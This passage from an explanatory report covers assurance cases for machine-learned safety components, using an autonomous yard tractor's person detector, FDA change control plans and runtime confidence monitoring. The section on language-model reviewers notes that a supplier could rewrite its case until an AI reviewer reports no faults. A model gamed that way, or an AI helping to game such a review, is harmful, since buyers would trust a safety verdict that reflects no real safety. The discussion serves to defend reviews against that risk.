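A list of fallacies helps with the second and third questions. Eliminative argumentation is a method for the fourth. Instead of collecting support for a claim, the reviewer lists its defeaters and tries to eliminate them one by one. For the claim that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters, the list might begin like this:

| Reason for doubt | What would eliminate it | Status |
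|---|---|---|
| The supplier installed a different version | Matching hashes | Eliminated |
| The sealed recordings leaked | The access log | Eliminated |
| The labellers overlooked people in the dark | A check against thermal images | Eliminated |
| The lens gets dirty in daily use | A tested lens monitor | Eliminated |
| Nobody in the recordings wore a heavy winter coat | Recordings from January | Open |

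Eliminating four doubts out of five does not make a claim 80 per cent certain. The remaining doubt may be the most serious, and a supplier could improve the ratio by adding ten trivial doubts and eliminating all of them.

To find more doubts, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The yard could ask two people to spend a day arguing that a tractor will hit somebody within a year. They would probably ask about the wiper early on.

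Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines this search with a stricter check of the logic. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three layers of assessment. Reviewers first check that the reasoning is valid and that the evidence supports it. They then look for defeaters, and the supplier has to answer each one or show that the remaining doubt poses a negligible risk. No one may calculate a numerical confidence until both steps are complete. The goal is a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the verdict. This is a demanding standard for a learned component, because its behaviour on a single rainy night could provide such information.

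The method also separates what a test measured from what the result means. To judge whether a result E can support a claim C, reviewers can compare how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

If a result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the logarithm of the ratio is zero and the result is no evidence for the claim. A good detector that misses one person in 10,000 would get through the yard's 3,688 sealed encounters without a miss 69 per cent of the time. A bad one that misses two in 1,000 would do so 0.06 per cent of the time. A clean result is therefore about 1,100 times as likely from the good detector, which makes it strong evidence.

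The site trial's 600 encounters without a collision are almost useless for distinguishing the two detectors. If the scanner catches all but one in 1,000 of the people the detector misses, the chance of no collision is 99.99 per cent with the good detector and 99.88 per cent with the bad one, a ratio of 1.001. A reviewer who did this calculation first would have known to ask for the detector's own misses.

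### Can a number express confidence in a case?

Some researchers want to calculate how confident a buyer should be in the top claim. The calculation could show how much confidence the buyer loses when a supplier does less work. Engineers already put less effort into parts that pose smaller risks. For example, the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at a much lower level, according to slides by Rushby (2017).

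In their 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such techniques. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway then produced counterexamples in which the calculations gave implausible answers.

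A simple invented method shows how that can happen. Suppose a tractor has ten hazards, and a reviewer scores the case by averaging the confidence that the supplier has dealt with each. Nine hazards score 99 per cent. The tenth, a failed scanner, scores zero because the supplier has done nothing about it. The average is 89 per cent, which sounds reassuring even though a failed scanner could kill people.

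Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier method erred in the other direction, making confidence too low. They multiplied the confidence in all the sub-claims, so five sub-claims at 95 per cent gave 77 per cent. If each of those five had depended on five more at 95 per cent, the result would have been 28 per cent. They no longer recommend this method for general use, because the result for the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument.

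A new method for combining confidence in sub-claims takes account of why a claim has several of them. Suppose the yard checks that the tested detector is the one in the tractor by comparing hashes and by inspecting the supplier's installation records. It is 90 per cent confident that each check would reveal a substitution. Because both checks address the same doubt, together they justify at least 90 per cent confidence, and 99 per cent if they would fail independently. Multiplying the two figures would give only 81 per cent, as if the second check had reduced confidence.

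Bloomfield and Rushby say Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not work against the new method, partly because reviewers look for unanswered defeaters before they calculate a score. In the example with ten hazards, the failed scanner is an unanswered defeater, so the case fails before scoring. They also argue that vague words are dangerous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. Yet they admit that numbers can mislead too, as when managers relied on optimistic risk estimates before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986.

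This answers the counterexamples well but not Graydon and Holloway's main complaint. The scores still begin with assessors' personal judgements, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer mathematics and worked examples but no trial showing that people who use the method make better decisions. The yard should not treat a case's score of 95 per cent as a reason to accept a tractor, but it could use a rough calculation to see which claim would benefit most from another month of testing.

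### Does arguing for safety make people see it?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to asking engineers to argue that a system is safe, because confirmation bias may lead them to notice the evidence in favour and overlook the rest. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave similarly criticised safety cases for tending to argue that a machine is safe instead of examining why it might not be, which makes them self-fulfilling prophecies. He recommended renaming them "risk cases".

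One defender, Wilkinson, a safety consultant who reviewed Leveson's paper on the subject, replied that experienced practitioners already understood these issues and that mature systems, such as Britain's, had mostly dealt with them. The Nimrod case, which was also British, makes that hard to accept without qualification, although it came from military aviation and the ministry has since rewritten its rules.

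Others rely on review. Andrew Rae's summary of an email debate among safety specialists, in *The Next Accident Awaits*, treats the bias as a subject of real scientific disagreement and records the view that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. Leveson (2014) replied in the same publication that "review will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate."

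In the yard example, an adversarial reviewer could find the fault in claim 1.3 by reading carefully, but could not learn from reading how the detector performs in a kind of weather that nobody has tested. Defeaters and counter-cases reduce the bias only if somebody without a stake in the answer chooses the doubts, because a supplier that has to list defeaters can pick the ones it has already answered.

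### Do assurance cases lead to better decisions?

There is very little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three safety researchers at York, observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified the approach with theory and with plausible, common-sense arguments.

A fair test of whether an assurance case helps reviewers would give two groups the same set of systems, some with known dangerous faults. One group would get a full argument for each system, and the other only the test reports. Researchers would then count how often each group accepted a dangerous system or rejected a sound one. In the two studies co-written by NASA researchers, Greenwell and colleagues showed that published arguments contain fallacies, and Graydon and Holloway showed that methods for scoring arguments lack validation. Both findings are reasons to review a case carefully,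 but neither study measured whether having the case helped.

The Nimrod accident doesn't settle the question either. The aircraft's safety case did harm by giving false reassurance. But the design flaws had gone unnoticed for years before anyone wrote the case, and Haddon-Cave regarded the case as the best opportunity to find them. A buyer can reasonably require a case because it lets others challenge the supplier's reasoning, but whether it also makes the machine safer depends on someone doing so.

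### Who should do the review

Reviewing an assurance case takes different skills from writing one. Kelly warns that organisations recognise the need for people who can write a case but often overlook the need for people who can criticise it. Powell and Oswald recommend that British national security bodies invest in technical, ethical and legal skills for this work, with help from government centres of AI expertise. For the tractor, the yard needs at least someone who understands machine learning, a safety engineer, and someone who works in the yard at night. The reviewers could also borrow checklists from other industries. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors appendices on common problems with safety cases and on the Nimrod aircraft.

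Independence means that the reviewer loses nothing by finding a fault. DO-178C requires more of it for more critical software. By Rushby's count, someone independent has to confirm 33 of the 71 objectives at the most critical level, but only 5 of the 26 at a lower level.

A supplier that hires its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, so the buyer should choose and pay the reviewer, but that alone is not enough. QinetiQ approved reports it had not read, even though it was advising the ministry, not BAE. It had never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting. The ministry had assigned a fairly junior employee to manage the task.

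The yard could write these terms into the reviewer's contract:

- The fee is the same whatever the verdict, and the reviewer has no other business with the supplier.
- The reviewer reports to the yard's managing director, not to the person responsible for getting the tractors into service on time.
- The report lists every document the reviewer opened, and every one the reviewer asked for and did not get.
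- The reviewer spends at least two shifts in the yard, one of them at night.
- The yard's managers answer each deficiency in writing before they accept the tractors.

Two reviewers are better than one if they work separately at first, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many faults both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. If all faults are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, so perhaps one remains. If only 2 were the same, the estimated total would be 60, and they would have found 20. Some faults are harder to spot than others, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

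### Using a language model as a reviewer

Because manual review requires expensive expertise, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) explores ways to automate part of it. A buyer can now give a whole case to a general-purpose language model and ask for reasons to doubt each claim. Before relying on the answers, the buyer should measure how many faults the model finds in similar cases.

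The yard could take a case that people have already reviewed thoroughly and plant 20 faults in it, such as a test report for the wrong version or a missing condition in a claim. If the model raises 45 objections and 17 of them identify planted faults, its detection rate is 85 per cent, but with only 20 faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent. Somebody also has to check the other 28 objections, which takes nearly five hours at ten minutes each. That is worth the time if even one of them identifies a real fault that the human reviewers missed.

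The model can work only with the documents it receives. It could detect from the tractor's case alone that claim 1.3 had lost its condition and that a specification had been offered in place of a test. It could find the four missed people only if the yard also supplied the raw logs. It could have counted the open hazards in the Nimrod's case, but somebody would still have had to look inside the aircraft for the fire suppression system.

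The yard should not tell the supplier which model it uses or what instructions it gives the model. A supplier who knew this could rewrite its case until the model's review listed no faults, without changing the tractor. If the supplier used the same model to write the case, the review may miss the same faults the model missed when writing. The case probably contains trade secrets, so the yard needs the supplier's permission before sending it to an outside service.

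## Acceptance and later updates

After the review, the yard's managers have to decide what to do with the tractors. They have more choices than yes or no:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence covers the whole operating domain | Delivery of the version that the yard tested |
| Accept for a narrower domain | The evidence holds in some conditions but not others | Something that keeps the machine within those conditions |
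| Accept with safeguards or monitoring | One specific doubt remains, and an extra measure controls it | Tests of the extra measure |
| Defer | The supplier can probably produce the missing evidence | A list of what is missing, and a date |
| Reject | Test results contradict the claim, and the supplier has no credible repair | Another way to get the work done |

Monitoring alone is suitable when the doubt is about minor harm. A log of people the tractor failed to detect might not reveal the danger until the tractor has hit somebody. If the doubt is about injury, the yard needs a safeguard that acts before anyone is hurt, such as the monitor that stops a tractor when its lens is dirty.

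The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends task-based certification, a narrower form of acceptance. Testers certify a system for limited operations and add tasks as it matures, much as people gain qualifications in stages. The guidebook warns that judging performance can be subjective when a task involves complex decisions.

### Daytime only, at 6 km/h

Suppose the yard's detector had failed its sealed test of 3,688 encounters, in which it had to confirm every person by the time the tractor was 6 metres away. Before the test, the yard had also written down a fallback that allowed the tractors to work by day at up to 6 km/h if the detector confirmed everyone by 3 metres. At that speed, a tractor with worn tyres stops in 2.2 metres, which leaves about the same margin as before.

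| Condition | Encounters | Not confirmed by 6 m | Not confirmed by 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,475 | 3 | 0 |
| Dry night | 1,844 | 4 | 2 |
| Rainy night | 369 | 11 | 8 |

The three people in the first row stepped out from behind trailers, and the detector confirmed them when they were 4 to 5 metres away. That is too late at 10 km/h but early enough at 6 km/h.

Working only by day also allows the detector a higher miss rate, because the tractors would meet 20 people a day instead of 50, or 365,000 in 50 years. If the scanner misses one in 1,000 of the people the detector misses, the detector can miss one person in 365 and the yard can still expect no more than one collision in that time. The 1,475 clean encounters support a miss rate of at most one in 400, even after allowing for the two attempts in the contract, so the detector passes for slow daytime work, although it fails for night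 work on the same recordings.

The yard had to name the fallback in advance. If it had waited for the results and then picked a condition with no misses, a bad detector would have had extra chances to pass.

Before the tractors can start, they need a light sensor that stops them whenever the yard is darker than it was in any daytime test encounter. The supplier also has to show that the scanner still works on people the detector hasn't confirmed by 3 metres, who may be harder to detect. Slower tractors may also get in the way of other vehicles. The yard might still reasonably reject the tractors, because each trip would take two-thirds longer and people would still have to drive at night.

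### Why acceptance evidence expires

Each piece of evidence describes a particular version of the machine in particular surroundings. When either changes, some of the assurance case has to be redone:

| Change | What to redo | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the detector | Tests for misses and false alarms; the scanner's tests on people the detector misses; the log of erroneous behaviour | Speed, brake and coupling tests; the detector's safety requirements |
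| The supplier compresses the detector for a cheaper computer | The same tests, on the new computer; the number of images it handles per second | Records of the training data; brake tests, if the reaction time is the same |
| A new camera | Checks of its height, view and lens; detector tests on its images; the lens monitor's tests | Brake tests; tests of the scanner's own hardware |
| A new site | The operating domain, the list of hazards, the mix of conditions and the number of encounters; a site trial | Development records; results for conditions that both sites share |
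| Different conditions at the same site | Every claim that relied on the old conditions | The rest |

Retraining the detector affects the scanner's evidence even though the scanner hasn't changed. Sub-claim 1.3 is about the people the detector misses, and a retrained detector will miss different people. For example, the old detector might have missed people seen through a wet lens, whom the scanner caught, while the new one might miss people lying on the ground, whom the scanner may miss too.

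The Department of Defense's testing manual requires testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware. The test strategy must also list the measures that need re-evaluation as a system gains new sensors or data feeds.

Evidence can also become outdated when the machine hasn't changed. If the yard became busier and the tractors encountered 80 people a day, the expected number of collisions in 50 years would rise from 0.9 to about 1.5. In their earlier work on aircraft components, Asaadi and colleagues warn of "dataset shift", in which a learned component operates in surroundings unlike those in its training data. Even a new uniform for the night shift could cause this.

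Users may also change what a system is used for. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Users will make similar demands of autonomous systems, and testers will have to find out whether the systems can meet them.

The supplier should label every piece of evidence with the version, hardware, site and assumptions it depends on. When one of these changes, the yard can list the claims that need attention.

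### Terms for changing the system

The yard's contract could set out these steps:

1. **Fix the version.** The acceptance certificate lists the detector's hash, its score threshold, and the models of camera and computer. The supplier cannot install anything remotely without the yard's consent.
2. **Give notice.** The supplier describes a planned change 90 days ahead and names the claims it affects. An urgent security repair can go in sooner, but the tractors then work under tighter limits until the tests are finished.
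3. **Run a regression test**, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The yard runs the old and new versions on the same fresh, sealed encounters, and uses as many as for the original test.
4. **Compare the results by condition.** The yard compares the new version with the last one and with the one it originally accepted.
5. **Keep a way back.** Each tractor stores the previous version, and the yard's staff can restore it themselves.

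Comparing the versions under each condition matters because an update can help one user and harm another. Suppose a new version finds 10 of the 11 people the old one missed on rainy nights, but misses two people the old one found by day. The new version misses fewer people overall, but a yard that uses its tractors only by day is worse off.

Comparing each version only with the previous one would allow performance to decline slowly. If every update were allowed to miss up to 10 per cent more people than the version before it, ten updates could raise the miss rate to 2.6 times its original level without failing any comparison.

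The Pentagon's manual also requires testers to support a way to return to earlier versions or safer modes if a system performs badly. But going back isn't always safe. An old detector, for example, may not suit a camera installed since, and it may reopen a security hole. The evidence for the old version applies again only if everything it relied on is back in place.

### Approving some changes in advance

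Requiring full approval for every small improvement would discourage the supplier from making any. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has the most developed solution. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But a December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

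The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has the same three parts and describes them in detail:

- The **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states how often they will happen, whether software or a person will make them, and whether every device will change in the same way.
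- The **modification protocol** covers data, retraining, testing and installation. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance, keeps the test data away from the developers, and compares each new version with both the original and the last one. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install the change.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, and then of all of them together.

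The device must keep its intended use. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a model on more data of the same kind, or to accept images from another make of scanner. Significant changes outside the plan will probably need a new submission. Planned changes that don't follow the protocol will probably need one too, and the FDA can seize products or seek an injunction. *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes the same need for a new submission under the current edition.

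The 2024 edition lets a manufacturer repeat a failed test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The yard should reserve that decision for itself. Its own plan could look like this:

| Change allowed without new approval | Limits | Test before installation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the detector on more images | Same model design, camera and computer; at most twice a year | The full sealed test on fresh encounters, with no condition worse than in the original version |
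| Adjust the score threshold | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Misses and false alarms on fresh encounters |
| Fit a newer camera from the same maker | Same height, angle and resolution | The full sealed test, recorded through the new camera |

Higher speeds, new sites, longer hours and any change to the scanner would still need the yard's approval.

International medical device regulators now have guidance on predetermined change control plans too. According to the insurer Medmarc's blog post *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the guidance aims to harmonise the rules for software and does not address other uses. A tractor's plan also has to cover brakes and cameras.

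### What differs for vehicles and defence

The FDA expects tests of software that controls hardware to include the effect on the hardware. The same reasoning applies to nearly every software change on a vehicle. If a new detector took 0.2 seconds longer to report a person, a tractor moving at 10 km/h would travel another 56 centimetres before braking.

A supplier may also want to send the same update to every customer, but a version that passed at a dry inland depot could fail at the yard. The FDA's plans distinguish between changes to all devices and changes for one site. A vehicle plan should likewise distinguish between tests for all vehicles and tests for one site.

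The FDA reviews each plan before the product goes on sale and can punish a manufacturer that departs from it. A private yard has to do its own review and enforce the plan through the contract, mainly by using its rights to suspend use and withhold payment.

In defence, the program manager must set criteria that trigger new tests after a system enters service, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment. These rules govern when to test again, whereas an FDA plan also specifies which changes a supplier may make without asking permission.

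An enemy may also force an update. If enemy soldiers discover that a camouflage net hides them from a detector, the detector's users may need a new version within days, long before anyone can collect thousands of new encounters. A commander would have to choose between an old version with a known weakness and a new one with little evidence behind it. Sealed recordings prepared in advance would help, although they probably wouldn't include the new net.

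### Monitoring that feeds the case

Because testing before deployment is rarely complete, the guidebook recommends testing after acceptance, with continuous monitoring, regular trials in difficult conditions, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. It acknowledges that this takes staff and money, can disrupt work, and raises privacy concerns.

For the tractors, the most useful record is every stop that the scanner makes for a person the detector missed. The yard should keep the images from the ten seconds before each of these stops. It should also log:

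- the number of encounters, with the light and weather for each;
- the distance at which the detector confirmed each person;
- needless stops, and near misses that staff report;
- the installed version, the state of the lens, and braking distances.

Each entry should correspond to a claim or assumption that it helps to check. For example, the number of encounters can be used to check the assumption that there are no more than 50 a day.

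Some events, such as a collision or an unexpected version, call for an immediate stop and review. Others should trigger a review only when they reach a threshold. A detector exactly at its limit would miss about three people in 60 days, so the yard could order a review if the scanner catches seven or more people the detector missed in that time. A detector at the limit would reach seven by chance in about 3 per cent of 60-day periods, and one that missed three times as many people would do so in about 79 per cent. With six periods a year, a detector at the limit would cause a needless review about one year in five, which is tolerable.

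The scanner's record leaves out anyone both sensors missed. To look for those people, staff could label a random hour of recordings each week, with a thermal camera as a second source.

Gradual change, or drift, can show up before any misses do. For example, the average distance at which the detector confirms people might fall from 22 metres to 17. Placing the same dummy at the same spot every Monday helps to find the cause. If the detector's result for the dummy has also worsened, the yard should suspect the camera or computer. If it hasn't, the people or their surroundings have probably changed. Drift is a reason to test the detector again, though it doesn't prove that the detector is unsafe.

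The supplier will want the logged images for retraining and the yard will want them for testing, but the same images cannot be used for both. The yard could give the supplier the images from every other week and seal the rest before anyone looks at them.

When a review begins, the supplier should mark the affected claim as open in the assurance case. The yard's managers then choose again from the original list of decisions, so they may allow daytime work while the supplier investigates night-time operation.

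### Calculating confidence during operation

Because reviews take days and a machine may need to react within seconds, a dynamic assurance case adds measures of confidence that the system calculates as it runs. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) developed one for an uncrewed aircraft taxiing along a runway in a commercial flight simulator. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steered. The claim was that the aircraft stayed within 2 metres of the centreline.

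A second, simpler model calculated the probability that this claim was true. It combined the current image, the network's estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for unfamiliar images. It could also predict about two seconds ahead. If the calculated chance that the aircraft was too far from the line was at least 30 per cent, the claim no longer held. The system used these results to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Engineers chose the 30 per cent threshold by judgement, to balance the danger of leaving the runway against needless stops.

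Asaadi and colleagues compared the second model with the network's own estimates, using two versions of the network:

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Departures recognised: network | Departures recognised: second model | Safe moments recognised: network | Safe moments recognised: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
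| Afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

In the fourth row, which covers cloud, the network trained in clear weather detected almost none of the moments when the aircraft was too far from the line. The second model detected nearly all of them, but it also gave a false warning in a fifth of the safe moments. In the last row, the second model still missed a fifth of the departures.

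The team had no access to the network's training data, so it built the second model from about 37,000 other images, for which the simulator supplied the aircraft's true position. A buyer without the training data could try something similar, but would need another way to measure the true values. The evidence is limited to one claim, in simulation, at constant speed and without obstacles, and the researchers call themselves "cautiously optimistic". The second model also needs its own assurance.

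The method would be harder to apply to the yard's person detector. An aircraft's last position helps predict its next one, but the previous image may show no sign of a worker about to step out from behind a trailer. The tractor could still calculate confidence from the light, the rain and the state of its lens, and slow down when these resemble conditions in which the detector did badly.

A later study of a self-parking car, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), also calculates confidence in a safety case. Asaadi and colleagues would revise the written argument only between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people.

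### Systems that keep learning in service

So far, the detector has changed only when the supplier installed a new version, but some systems adjust their own parameters as they work. The guidebook says this is not yet widespread, and gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. People might not notice the change until the vehicle refused to cross a ploughed field. A system can also suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which new experience replaces nearly all of its original training. Training for rare but important situations is especially at risk, because everyday work seldom refreshes it. The advantage of learning during use is speed, as a system that adapts quickly may cope better with an enemy who keeps changing tactics.

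The guidebook describes test results for such a system as only a snapshot. If the yard's detector changed every night, each version would encounter about 50 people before the next replaced it. Fifty encounters without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 6 per cent.

The yard could instead test each night's version automatically on sealed recordings, and install it only if it missed nobody. To keep the chance of ever installing a bad version below 5 per cent over a year of 365 versions, the yard would need about 8,900 encounters, which take six months to collect. The calculation holds only if learning continues on a separate copy that receives neither the test results nor anything that depends on them. The recordings would not test the system in conditions that arose after the yard made them.

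Acceptance evidence can cover a system that learns if the safety claim doesn't depend on what it learns. A tractor could safely learn the quickest route if fixed software controlled its speed and its reaction to people. This approach fails for the detector. If the yard didn't count on a constantly changing detector for safety, the scanner alone would have to miss no more than one person in 912,500.

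The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries for them. It is still working out its approach to generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after sale. For the yard, the sensible arrangement is to let the tractors collect images but not learn from them. The supplier can retrain the detector elsewhere, and each new version must pass the regression test before it is installed on a tractor.
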